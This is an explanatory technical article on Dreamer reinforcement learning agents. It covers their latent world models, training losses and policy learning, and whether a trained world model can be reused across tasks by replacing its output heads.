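# Latent imagination in Dreamer agents, and whether one world model can serve many tasks by changing its heads

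## World models, heads and what transfer between tasks means

Dreamer is a family of reinforcement learning agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues have been building since 2019. A Dreamer agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions, and then practises on those predictions instead of in the environment. According to Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the second version was the first agent of this kind to outperform humans at Atari games. The third collected diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations, and the fourth, from 2025, learned its world model from 2,500 hours of recorded human play.

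A learned model of an environment might be reusable across tasks. The physics of a simulated robot stays the same when its task changes from walking to jumping, so the new task may need only a new output network on top of the old model. The shorthand for this idea is "swap the decoder". Whether it works depends a good deal on what "decoder" and "task" mean.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

In their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe the field's problem as that of an agent that must learn how to behave by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation (often a camera image) and picks an action. The environment returns a new observation and a reward, a single number that scores what just happened. The policy is the rule that turns past observations into the next action.

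A good policy earns a lot of reward over time, which can mean giving up some now. The quantity to maximise is the return,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84, so the agent has a slight reason to hurry. As a rough rule the agent takes account of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. That gives 100 steps for the first Dreamer, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, trained with γ = 0.99. The third uses 0.997, or about 330 steps.

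The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. Value therefore depends on both the reward and the policy, so changing either makes old value estimates wrong.

Model-free methods adjust the policy directly from rewards earned in the environment. They are simple but need a lot of data. Murphy notes that strong model-free agents for Atari use millions of frames, or many days of play, to reach scores that humans reach in minutes. Model-based methods first learn to predict the environment, then use those predictions to choose actions.

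An agent can use a world model in two ways. In decision-time planning, it searches over possible action sequences at every step, scores each with the model and acts on the best. Dreamer instead uses background planning, in which the model generates simulated experience and the agent trains an ordinary policy on it, so it can later act without searching. This choice affects reuse because a decision-time planner can take a model trained on data without rewards and optimise any reward it is given, whereas a trained policy is already fitted to the reward it learned from.

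### Why predict in a compact latent space

The first Dreamer receives images of 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers per frame. A model that predicts images has to produce all of these numbers for every imagined step. Dreamer and its predecessor PlaNet instead predict a latent state, a compact vector that summarises what the agent has observed so far. In PlaNet, this state consists of 30 random numbers and a deterministic recurrent vector of 200 numbers, so it is roughly fifty times smaller than the image.

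Skipping image generation saves a lot of computation because model-based agents make so many predictions. To choose one action, PlaNet tries 1,000 candidate action sequences, each 12 steps long, and refines them over 10 rounds. That comes to 120,000 predicted states for a single decision. The planner uses only the predicted reward from each, so generating an image for every state would be mostly waste. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020), a comparison of visual model designs, also identifies fast prediction in latent space as PlaNet's main advantage. The small memory footprint of latent states lets Dreamer imagine thousands of trajectories in parallel.

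Reconstructing pixels has another drawback, which is more relevant to reuse. A network of limited size trained to minimise image error may reduce it more by getting the background right than by tracking the small moving object that matters for control. Murphy discusses this as "objective mismatch".

### Two predecessors: World Models and PlaNet

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained their agent in separate stages. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, then trained a vision network to compress each frame into a short vector from which it could redraw the frame. Next, they trained a recurrent network to predict the next vector from the current one and the action. Finally, they trained the controller, a linear map with 867 parameters, compared with about 4.8 million in the rest of the agent. The agent averaged 906 points over 100 trials of a car racing game, where an average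 of 900 counts as solving the task. In this experiment, they used rewards to train the controller but not the vision or prediction networks.

In a second experiment, on a shooting game where the player dodges fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the model's predictions. In the actual game, it survived about 1,100 time steps, well above the 750 needed to solve the game. But the controller could exploit the model's mistakes. When they reduced the randomness of the predictions, it scored 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 inside the model but 193 in the actual game, slightly worse than random play. Reusing an old model carries the same risk, since a new reward may push the policy towards states that the old data hardly covered.

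Ha and Schmidhuber also saw the difficulty with reuse. Their vision network reproduced the brick pattern on the walls of the shooting game but missed road tiles that mattered in the racing game, because nothing in its training distinguished useful detail from decoration. Training it together with a reward predictor might fix that, but they warned that the network might then need retraining before it could be used for a new task. Much of the later evidence on Dreamer concerns this trade-off.

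In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) trained PlaNet's encoder, latent dynamics, image decoder and reward predictor jointly instead of in stages, on data that the agent kept collecting as it improved. PlaNet has no policy or value network and plans by search at every step. The image decoder provides a training signal but is not used for planning. On six simulated control tasks, PlaNet came close to the performance of a strong model-free agent with, on average, 200 times fewer episodes. Hafner and colleagues already suggested that the learned dynamics could be independent of any one task and so transfer to others, and they trained a single agent on all six tasks.

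When the reward changes, a pure planner like PlaNet needs only a new reward-prediction network. Dreamer keeps PlaNet's world model but replaces the search with a trained policy and value function. This cut training time per million environment steps from 11 hours to under 5, and the value function lets the agent account for rewards beyond the end of its imagined trajectories. However, the policy and value networks are each specific to one task.

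### The heads of a Dreamer agent

An encoder and a latent dynamics model produce the latent state. Everything else is a head, a small network that reads one quantity out of that state. The version of Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, usually known as DreamerV3, has five:

- The **image decoder** reconstructs the observation. It depends on what the scene looks like, and the goal makes no difference to it.
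- The **reward head** predicts the reward, so it depends on the task by definition.
- The **continue head** predicts whether the episode goes on. It depends on the task's rule for ending: falling over may finish one task and merely slow down another.
- The **policy head**, or actor, chooses the action.
- The **value head**, or critic, estimates the return under the current policy. Like the policy head, it depends on the task.

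The word "decoder" is used in different ways. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), for example, counts the networks that predict reward and continuation among DreamerV3's decoders. In the narrow sense, the decoder is only the head that reconstructs observations, so "swap the decoder" would mean replacing a head that a change of reward doesn't affect.

Changing the heads, even in the broad sense, takes more work than the phrase suggests. Suppose a Dreamer agent has learned to make a simulated two-legged robot walk forwards, and someone now wants it to walk backwards. The agent needs a new reward head, trained on examples of latent states paired with the new reward. If the new reward is a formula, one can compute it for all the stored experience (relabelling); otherwise the agent has to collect new examples from the environment.

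The new reward also makes the value head wrong. A state in which the robot strides forwards at speed used to have a high expected return and now has a low one, and the policy head has learned to reach exactly those states. Both heads need retraining on imagined trajectories scored by the new reward head. The main attraction of this approach is that it takes computing time but no new interaction with the environment, provided the model predicts well wherever the new policy leads. Its predictions may be poor if the robot never stepped backwards in the stored data.

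DreamerV3 trains the latent state on the errors of the reward and continue heads as well as those of the image decoder, so the part meant for reuse has already adapted somewhat to the old task. Ha and Schmidhuber were wary of this arrangement, although the image decoder works against the adaptation by making the state retain detail that the reward ignores.

### Four ways in which tasks differ

Researchers use "task" for very different things. Murphy reserves "multi-task" for problems that differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards, and treats a mere change of goal separately. Sasso, Sabatelli and Wiering (2021), in *Fractional Transfer Learning for Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, list the possible differences as the states, the actions, the reward function and the transitions between states. For agents that learn from images, a slightly different division is more useful:

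- **Reward.** The robot and its world stay the same and the goal changes.
- **Body and action space.** The robot has other limbs or joints, so its actions are vectors of another length or meaning.
- **Dynamics.** The same actions have different effects, for example because the floor is slippery or the robot carries a load.
- **Appearance.** The camera, colours or background change and nothing else does.

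These changes often occur together. For example, moving from one legged robot to another changes the body, and usually the dynamics and appearance too. The table shows what each change should require on its own.

| Part of the agent | New reward | New body or actions | New dynamics | New appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and image decoder | keep | adapt | keep | adapt |
| Latent dynamics | keep | adapt, with new action inputs | adapt | keep |
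| Reward head | replace | usually adapt | keep | keep |
| Continue head | replace if the ending rule changes | usually adapt | keep | keep |
| Policy head | retrain | replace | retrain | keep |
| Value head | retrain | retrain | retrain | keep |

These entries are what one would expect in theory. "Keep" assumes that a given latent vector retains its meaning. Further training of the encoder can break this assumption by shifting the vectors, and every head that uses them then has to be adapted.

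Sasso and colleagues sorted Dreamer's parts in a similar way when they transferred it between simulated robots. They gave new random weights to the last layer of the policy head and to the connections that feed actions into the dynamics model, since the old weights there would be useless for a new body. They kept the encoder, the image decoder and the rest of the dynamics model, reasoning that all the robots ran in the same physics simulator. For the last layers of the reward and value heads, they added a fraction of the old weights to new random ones. All the weights could still change in later training.

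### How to measure transfer

Transfer is usually measured against an agent of the same design that learns the new task from scratch. Sasso and colleagues, drawing on earlier surveys, distinguish three comparisons. Initial performance, or "jumpstart", is the score before much training on the new task. Overall performance is the average score across the whole training run, and final performance is the level the agent reaches by the end. In their experiments, they recorded a score every 10,000 steps for a million steps. They averaged all the scores for overall performance and used the scores from the last 100,000 steps for final performance.

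Measures of transfer can disagree. If an agent that reuses a world model starts at 300 points and one trained from scratch starts at 20, but both finish at 900, reuse has provided only a head start. Transfer is negative when reuse leaves the agent worse off than training from scratch.

The comparison also leaves out the two million steps, twice the budget of the new task, for which the agents that supplied the old weights had already trained in Sasso and colleagues' experiments. Leaving these steps out is fair if the old model was trained for another purpose or will serve many tasks, but it overstates the benefit of reuse if the old model was trained only for one transfer.

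A zero-shot score measures how well the agent does on a new task with no new interaction, and a few-shot score allows a small amount. Even in the zero-shot case, the agent needs the new reward in some form, typically as a formula for relabelling old data. "Zero-shot" can also describe moving a controller from a learned model to the real environment while the task stays the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the term this way for Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball-dodging controller, which moved from the model's predictions to the actual game.

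Four test beds supply most of the evidence:

- **DeepMind Control Suite:** simulated robots and pendulums, where episodes last 1,000 steps and each step earns between 0 and 1, so that a perfect score is near 1,000 (the first Dreamer averaged 823 over 20 tasks).
- **Meta-World:** fifty manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, for one simulated robot arm, so the body stays fixed while goals and objects change.
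- **Atari:** dozens of arcade games, each with its own look, rules and scoring, which makes transfer from one to another a hard test.
- **Minecraft:** an open world that the game generates afresh each time, where rewards are rare and one set of rules supports many different goals.

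## The recurrent latent dynamics model and how it is trained

A head swap keeps the encoder and the latent dynamics model, so its success depends on what those two networks have learned. The first three Dreamers use a recurrent state-space model (RSSM) for the dynamics, a design that Hafner and colleagues introduced with PlaNet. The fourth, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, uses a new objective and architecture instead.

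### One step of the model

The latent state of an RSSM has two parts. The recurrent state, h, is a vector that a recurrent network computes from the past without any randomness. The random state, z, is a sample from a probability distribution. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the *Nature* version of the DreamerV3 paper, break each time step into these operations:

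1. The recurrent network computes $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ from the previous state and action. The new image plays no part yet.
2. The dynamics predictor turns $h_t$ alone into a distribution $p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$ over the random state. This is the model's forecast.
3. The encoder combines $h_t$ with the new image $x_t$ and outputs its own distribution, $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$.
4. The heads read $h_t$ and a sample of the random state together.

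When the agent acts, or trains its world model on stored experience, it has an image at every step and uses the encoder's sample. In imagination there are no images, so the model samples from the forecast in step 2, passes the sample to the heads, and feeds it back into step 1 with the next action. The heads process both kinds of sample in the same way, so the accuracy of imagined rewards is limited by how closely the forecast matches the encoding.

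One of PlaNet's test tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart, shows why the recurrent state matters. The camera is fixed, so the cart can slide out of view. The images are then nearly useless, and h has to carry the cart's position and speed until it reappears.

Forecasts can stay usable for many frames. Given five images from an unseen video and all the later actions, DreamerV3 predicted the next 45 frames. The model made these predictions in latent space, and the image decoder only converted them into viewable images.

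### Why the state needs both parts

A purely deterministic state allows only one future for each sequence of actions. If a ball may bounce left or right, a network that minimises squared error predicts something in between, which never happens. Hafner and colleagues also expected a planner to exploit the errors of such a model, as Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball-dodging controller had done when they reduced the randomness in its model.

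A purely random state makes it hard for the model to remember information, because everything it stores must pass through a new random draw at every step. In theory, the network could learn to set the variance of some components to zero and so keep them exact, but training may not find that solution.

Hafner and colleagues trained PlaNet on six control tasks with five random seeds, using the full RSSM, only its deterministic part, or only its random part. Both parts mattered on all six tasks, and the agent did not learn without the random part. The researchers suggested that the tasks look random to the agent because it cannot fully observe the starting position, and that noise in the predictions may give the planner a safety margin.

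I would not read this as a general law, one might say, and the later record supports some caution.

TD-MPC2, an agent that combines a policy network with planning, learns deterministic latent dynamics. DreamerV3 only matches TD-MPC2 on 20 simulated robot tasks with joint readings as input, although it does better from images. The deterministic version of PlaNet may therefore have failed more because of how PlaNet plans than because of a limitation of latent models in general.

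The RSSM also requires all information from an image to pass through the random sample z. If the image fed directly into h, the image decoder could reconstruct it from information that is unavailable when the model forecasts.

### The training objective

The agent trains the world model on sequences from its stored experience. For each time step, DreamerV3's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

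The first part covers the three heads that belong to the world model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

Each term is low when its head gave a high probability to what happened. The first term measures how well the image decoder reconstructs $x_t$. If the decoder outputs a Gaussian with fixed variance, as in PlaNet, this term equals the squared error over all pixels, up to a constant. The second term measures how well the reward head predicts the reward. The third does the same for the continue head, a yes-or-no classifier whose target $c_t$ is 1 while the episode goes on and 0 when it ends. The first Dreamer predicted a discount factor instead, and only for tasks that can end early.

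The other two parts compare the forecast with the encoding. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \sum_z q(z) \ln \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

Suppose the next image will show whether a door opened to the left or to the right. The forecast gives each direction a probability of one half, while the encoder, which receives the image, assigns probability one to one of them. The divergence is then ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which means the image added one bit of information to the forecast.

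Reducing this number has two effects. It moves the forecast towards the encoding, so that imagined states resemble those the encoder would have produced. It also moves the encoding towards the forecast, so that the latent state sheds details the model cannot predict. DreamerV3 gives each effect its own term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max(1, \text{KL}[\text{sg}(q) \,\|\, p]) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max(1, \text{KL}[q \,\|\, \text{sg}(p)])$$

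The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats its argument as a constant. The dynamics loss therefore adjusts the forecast, and the representation loss, with a tenth of the weight, adjusts the encoding. Below the floor of 1 nat, called free bits, the loss has no gradient. Without this floor, the model could make the future trivial to predict by encoding nothing about the image.

These terms train the model to predict one step ahead, but imagination makes many predictions in a row. For PlaNet, Hafner and colleagues developed latent overshooting, an extra loss that also trains predictions several steps ahead. It helped several other latent models, but the RSSM did not need it, and the first Dreamer omitted it.

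### Which gradients reach the shared model

The image, reward and continue loss terms all depend on h and z, so backpropagation carries their errors through the heads into the encoder and the recurrent network. The latent state therefore adapts to the old task's reward.

The policy and value heads are different, at least in the first two versions of Dreamer. The agent holds the world model fixed while it trains these heads, so their errors do not change the latent state.

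DreamerV3 does not fully separate learning the world model from learning the value function. It trains the value head on imagined trajectories and also, with a weight of 0.3, on replayed experience. In one experiment, Hafner and colleagues stopped "reward and value prediction gradients" from shaping the latent state, which implies that value errors normally do shape it. This matters for reusing the world model on a new task because the value depends on the old task's policy as well as its reward.

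### Three versions of the random state

In the first Dreamer, z consists of 30 Gaussian numbers, and a network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each. The KL term has a weight of 1 and a floor of 3 nats.

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, which replaced the Gaussians with 32 categorical variables of 32 classes each. A sample is a vector of 1,024 entries, 32 of them ones and the rest zeros. Picking a class has no useful derivative, so the backward pass uses the gradient of the class probabilities instead, a method called the straight-through estimator.

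Categorical states did better than Gaussian ones on 42 of 55 Atari games, worse on 8 and about the same on 5. Hafner and colleagues said they did not know why, but offered several guesses. One is that categorical states better handle sudden changes, such as entering a new room, because they can put probability on two quite different outcomes, whereas a Gaussian has a single peak and cannot cover both well.

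DreamerV2 also introduced KL balancing, the forerunner of DreamerV3's two separate terms. Early in training the forecast is poor, so pulling the encoding towards it would do harm. DreamerV2 therefore puts a weight of 0.8 on moving the forecast towards the encoding and 0.2 on moving the encoding towards the forecast. This did better than equal weights on 44 games, worse on 6 and about the same on 5. Both comparisons used two seeds per game and a slightly earlier version of the agent, but the margins are wide enough that this hardly matters.

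DreamerV3 was designed to use one configuration for every domain, whereas DreamerV2 needed a KL weight of 0.1 for Atari and 1 for continuous control. A strong KL term helps to discard the detail in a 3D scene that is irrelevant to control, but in a game with simple graphics it may also discard a single pixel that matters. DreamerV3 handles both cases by combining the floor of 1 nat with the small weight on the representation loss.

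Three further measures deal with numbers that become too large:

- **Uniform mixing.** The KL divergence explodes if the forecast gives almost no probability to a class that then occurs. DreamerV3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into both the forecast and the encoding. With 32 classes, no class can then fall below a probability of about 0.0003, which caps the divergence at roughly 8 nats per variable.
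- **Symlog.** The function symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1) compresses large values and barely changes small ones: 1,000 becomes 6.9, and 0.1 becomes 0.095. DreamerV3 applies it to vector observations such as joint readings, both as inputs and as reconstruction targets.
- **Two-hot rewards.** The reward head outputs probabilities over a row of fixed values, or bins, that run from about −485 million to 485 million and lie closer together near zero. The training target splits its weight between the two nearest bins. If 1 and 2 were neighbouring bins, a reward of 1.3 would put 0.7 on the first and 0.3 on the second. The size of the gradient then no longer depends on the size of the reward.

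DreamerV3 also initializes the last layer of the reward and value heads to zero, because random initial weights can make the heads predict large rewards that do not exist, which delays learning. The same precaution makes sense when adding a new head to a trained world model.

| | First Dreamer | DreamerV2 | DreamerV3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random state | 30 Gaussian numbers | 32 categorical variables, 32 classes each | categorical variables, with more classes in larger models |
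| KL weight | 1 | 0.1 on Atari, 1 for continuous control | 1 on the forecast, 0.1 on the encoding |
| KL floor | 3 nats | none | 1 nat |
| Reward loss | squared error | squared error | two-hot classification |
| Episode end | predicted discount, only where episodes can end early | predicted discount | continue head |

Hafner and colleagues removed these measures one at a time in tests on 14 tasks. KL balancing and free bits contributed most, followed by return normalisation and the two-hot loss. Each was critical on some tasks but made no difference on others.

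### What each training signal contributes

The image and the reward both shape the latent state. For the first Dreamer, Hafner and colleagues compared three ways of training the world model on the DeepMind Control Suite. One reconstructed images, one predicted only rewards, and one used a contrastive objective. The contrastive version replaced the image decoder with a network trained to pick out which image in a batch belongs to a given latent state, which requires telling images apart but not reconstructing them.

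Reconstruction was best on most tasks. The contrastive version solved about half of the tasks, and reward prediction alone was not sufficient. Hafner and colleagues thought that rewards could suffice in principle, given a large and varied dataset. With limited data, and especially when rewards are rare, a single reward value per step gives the encoder little to learn from.

The DreamerV2 experiment is more informative about reuse. Hafner and colleagues kept all the heads but stopped the gradient of either the image decoder or the reward head before it reached the latent state. The blocked head still learned, but from a state shaped by other signals. The overall score is the share of the human world record, capped at 1 per game and averaged over 55 games.

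| Version of DreamerV2 | Overall score | Games better / worse / about the same |
|---|---|---|
| All gradients | 0.25 | – |
| No reward gradients | 0.24 | 15 / 22 / 18 |
| No image gradients | 0.01 | 3 / 51 / 1 |

The agent failed almost completely without image gradients but lost very little performance without reward gradients. Removing the reward gradients improved its performance on 15 games, perhaps because a state that does not specialise in past rewards generalises better to new situations.

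A reward head trained on a state it did not help shape is much like a new reward head added to a frozen world model, so the Atari result is encouraging for reuse. The result is limited, however, because the agent gathered its data while pursuing the same reward that the head had to predict, so the data covered the relevant situations well.

Training on image reconstruction can also lead the model to ignore small but important objects. DreamerV2 did worse than the model-free agents on Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspected that the image loss was the cause. The ball occupies a single pixel, so leaving it out barely increases the loss.

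In the corresponding DreamerV3 test on 14 tasks, performance again depended mostly on reconstruction. Hafner and colleagues concluded that future versions might pretrain the world model on data without rewards.

### Raising the weight of the reward

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *HarmonyDream* that the reward loss can matter a great deal if its weight is high enough, although the Atari result might suggest otherwise. The image loss adds up errors over every pixel and colour, while the reward loss concerns a single number. In their measurements the reward loss was about a hundred times smaller, so the image loss dominates when the two have equal weights.

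They trained DreamerV2 on three Meta-World tasks (pulling a lever, pulling a handle sideways and hammering a screw) with reward weights of 1, 10 and 100. Changing only this weight made the agent learn considerably faster. To see why, they trained agents on a fixed set of recorded experience from the lever task. With a weight of 1, the model learned a false connection between the arm's movement and the lever's, so it predicted that the lever would move when the arm did, and it predicted the wrong reward. With a weight of 100, it tracked whether the lever had gone up. Removing the image loss gave worse and more erratic results, as in the first Dreamer's ablation.

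The best weight varies by task, so HarmonyDream learns it. For each loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ (image, reward and KL) it adds a trainable number $\sigma_i$ and minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{\mathcal{L}_i}{\sigma_i} + \ln(1 + \sigma_i)$$

Without the 1 inside the logarithm, the best value of $\sigma_i$ would equal the average loss, so every loss would be scaled to 1. That is a problem for very small losses. A reward loss of 0.01 would get a weight of 100, and the weight would keep growing as the loss shrank. With the 1 included, a loss of 0.01 gets a weight of about 9.5.

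Ma and colleagues compared this version with ordinary DreamerV2 on six Meta-World tasks, with five runs each. It succeeded in more than 75% of attempts at pushing an object and more than 90% at an assembly task, neither of which DreamerV2 meaningfully learned. On two tasks from RLBench, another robot benchmark, success rose by 28 and 50 percentage points. Combined with DreamerV3, the method averaged 136.5% of human performance on Atari with only 100,000 steps of experience per game. On the standard DeepMind Control Suite, where the robot is large and the background plain, the gains were only marginal, as Ma and colleagues expected.

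These findings are compatible with the DreamerV2 ablation. DreamerV2 trained on 200 million frames per game, enough for the image loss to capture most of what mattered. Ma and colleagues trained their agents for between 250,000 and a million steps on Meta-World, where the important object is often small. Reward information seems most useful when data are scarce and the relevant detail takes up few pixels.

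Automatic loss balancing does not always help. *DyMoDreamer* (2025), which adds three loss terms to DreamerV3, reports that a similar balancing rule matched fixed weights on Pong but did worse on Krull, Boxing and Road Runner. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) nevertheless describes the same kind of rule for a world model that learns many tasks, where the losses are harder to balance by hand.

For reuse, a higher reward weight sharpens the trade-off that Ha and Schmidhuber described.

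### Predicting something other than the image

The image decoder provides a signal for training the latent state, and its target need not be an image. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) uses a non-image target to train a racing drone. The agent receives a 64 × 64 black-and-white mask showing which pixels belong to a gate, measured rotation rates and motor speeds, and a list of the upcoming gates. It outputs commands for the four motors.

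In place of the image decoder, SkyDreamer has a head that predicts the drone's physical state. Its targets include:

- position and velocity, both in the room and relative to the next gate
- orientation, rotation rates and propeller speeds
- the angles at which the camera is mounted
- physical constants of the drone, such as thrust, drag and maximum motor speed

The simulator supplies these values during training, and the drone flies without them. Verraest and colleagues left the gate mask out of the targets because the physical state already determines it and because reconstructing it would have slowed training considerably.

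In simulation, position estimates were typically off by 10 to 15 cm and camera angles by about 1°. Estimates of maximum motor speed and thrust became accurate within about a second, but the drag estimate was hardly better than a guess. The errors were largest for quantities with little effect on what the drone senses.

On real drones, the agent completed 75 laps of three small tracks without a crash, at up to 13 m/s. On a larger track, it reached 21 m/s and completed five of six flights. In one flight, a draining battery cut the maximum motor speed from 3,200 to 2,200 radians per second, lower than any value in training. The agent's estimate followed the drop, and the drone adjusted its path and finished its laps.

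Unlike an ordinary image decoder, this head is also used during flight, when the agent uses the predicted position to decide when the drone has passed a gate and which gate comes next. In one aborted flight, a small error in this estimate prevented the switch to the next gate. Verraest and colleagues excluded that flight and then moved the switching threshold by 15 cm.

The flights test the complete system, so they do not show how much of its success comes from the choice of target. That choice also affects reuse. A new head for a goal that depends on position or speed could use a state that already contains them. But neither the mask nor the list of targets includes obstacles between the gates, so a new head for avoiding them would have no information about them.

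## Learning a policy from imagined trajectories

A Dreamer agent trains its policy head on imagined trajectories, and swapping heads for a new task means repeating this training. Some versions of Dreamer train the policy using only predicted states, rewards and values. Others also use the gradients of the dynamics network, which measure how much the next state would change if the action changed slightly.

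### One update, step by step

The first Dreamer begins with five episodes of random actions. It then alternates between 100 training updates and one new episode in the environment. In each update, as Hafner and colleagues set it out, the agent does the following:

1. It draws 50 stored sequences of 50 steps each. The encoder and the recurrent network turn them into 2,500 latent states, and the agent trains the world model on them.
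2. It starts an imagined trajectory from each of the 2,500 states. The policy head picks an action, the dynamics model samples the next latent state, and this repeats for 15 steps.
3. It applies the reward head and the value head to every imagined state.
4. It combines the predicted rewards and values into a target for each state, the lambda-return.
5. It changes the policy head so that the lambda-returns go up, and the value head so that its estimates move closer to them. The world model stays fixed during this step.

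One update covers 37,500 imagined steps. An episode contains 500 decisions because the agent repeats each action for two environment steps. The agent trains on about 7,500 imagined steps for each decision it makes in the environment.

Every imagined trajectory starts from a situation that actually occurred and runs for only 15 steps, which limits how far the model's errors can build up. If the head is swapped without new data, every trajectory starts somewhere the old policy went. The robot that now has to walk backwards would practise from moments when it was striding forwards, and 15 steps may be too few to stop and reverse. Longer trajectories match the current policy's behaviour better but amplify the model's errors. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) starts from this dilemma.

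### The lambda-return

The agent could score a state by adding up the 15 imagined rewards that follow it, but this ignores everything later. It could also take one reward and trust the value head for the rest, but early in training the value head is mostly wrong. The lambda-return averages over these options. Hafner and colleagues compute it backwards from the end of the trajectory:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}\big), \qquad R_T = v_T$$

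Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $c_t$ the output of the continue head, and $v_{t+1}$ the estimated value of the next state. If the continue head predicts that the episode has ended, $c_t$ is 0 and later rewards and values don't contribute to the target. With λ = 0, the target uses one reward and the next value. With λ = 1, it uses all the rewards up to the horizon and only the last value.

Suppose a three-step trajectory has γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, and the episode does not end. The rewards are 0, 0 and 1, the values of the next states are 0.5, 0.8 and 2, and the return after the last step equals the last value, 2.

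| Step | Calculation | Lambda-return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2) | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 2.8) | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.62) | 0.954 |

The reward arrives only at step 3, but the target for step 1 already reflects it. Averaging the estimates directly confirms that target. From step 1, looking one step ahead gives an estimate of 0.45, two steps 0.648, and three steps 2.268. Weighting these by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 again gives 0.954.

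All three main versions of Dreamer use λ = 0.95, which favours long estimates. Over 15 steps, the estimate that uses every imagined reward gets about 49% of the weight.

The recursion also shows how much an outdated value head distorts the targets. Suppose the new task gives no reward on any of the three steps, but the value head still comes from the old task. The lambda-returns are then 0.75, 1.17 and 1.8, which come entirely from the old task's values. Retraining the value head takes many rounds to remove this error. With the first Dreamer's settings (γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95, 15 steps), if every old value is 10 too high, the new target for the first imagined state is still about 9 too high.

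A value head that learns from its own predictions can also become unstable. The first Dreamer needed no protection against this. DreamerV2 computes the value head's training targets with a separate copy of it, refreshing the copy every 100 updates. DreamerV3 pulls the value head's predictions towards those of a copy whose weights are a moving average of the head's past weights.

### Sending the gradient through the dynamics

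The first Dreamer trains its policy head by differentiating the lambda-return. This return depends on predicted rewards and values, which depend on the imagined states, which depend on the actions. Each link is a neural network, so backpropagation can compute how a small change in the policy's weights would change the return. The result is called a pathwise gradient because it follows the path from the weights to the return.

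A toy model shows the calculation. The state s is a position on a line and starts at 0. The dynamics are s' = s + a, so an action is a step along the line. The policy always takes the same action, a = θ, and after each step the agent receives the reward −(s' − 1)², which is highest at position 1. After two steps the agent has visited positions θ and 2θ, and its return without discounting is

$$J(\theta) = -(\theta - 1)^2 - (2\theta - 1)^2$$

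At θ = 0 the agent never moves and J is −2. Backpropagation works from the end of the trajectory:

- **Second position.** The slope of its reward is −2(0 − 1) = 2, so a small move to the right raises the reward by twice that amount.
- **First position.** The slope of its own reward is also 2. Moving the first position moves the second by the same amount, which adds another 2 and makes 4.
- **Actions.** The gradient is 4 for the first action, which shifts both positions, and 2 for the second. Both actions equal θ, so the derivative of J is 4 + 2 = 6.

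The derivative of the return is 6 − 10θ, which is zero at θ = 0.6. The agent then visits 0.6, short of the target, and 1.2, past it, for a return of −0.2. A different reward would have different slopes at the two positions but would not change the derivative of the dynamics.

The extra 2 for the first action comes through the dynamics model, which is why a differentiable world model is useful for training a policy. Deng (2026), in *Backpropagating Through Simulation*, derives the general rule, here in the toy model's notation with f for the dynamics:

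$$\frac{ds_{t+1}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}\frac{da_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta}$$

In the toy model ∂f/∂s is 1, so influence passes along the trajectory unchanged. If the derivative were 1.5, the first action's effect on the state after 15 steps would be 292 times its immediate effect. If it were 0.5, the effect would be about 0.00006 times as large. These exploding and vanishing gradients make long trajectories hard to differentiate. The noise in the gradient also grows with the length of the trajectory. *Gradient-Based Co-Design of Systems and Reinforcement Learning Policies with Differentiable Simulators* (2026) explains that a learned value function can stand in for the later rewards, so the agent can differentiate through a shorter stretch. Dreamer's value head also serves this purpose.

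The toy policy has no randomness, whereas Dreamer samples both its actions and its latent states. Reparameterised sampling makes a random draw differentiable by separating out the noise:

$$a = \tanh(\mu + \sigma\,\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

The policy head outputs μ and σ, and the random number ε is sampled outside the network. The action is tanh(μ + σε), so with μ = 0.2, σ = 0.5 and ε = 1 it is tanh(0.7), or about 0.60. For that fixed ε, raising μ by 0.01 raises the action by about 0.006, so the derivative of the action with respect to μ is well defined. The first Dreamer samples its Gaussian latent states in the same way but without the tanh, which only keeps actions between −1 and 1.

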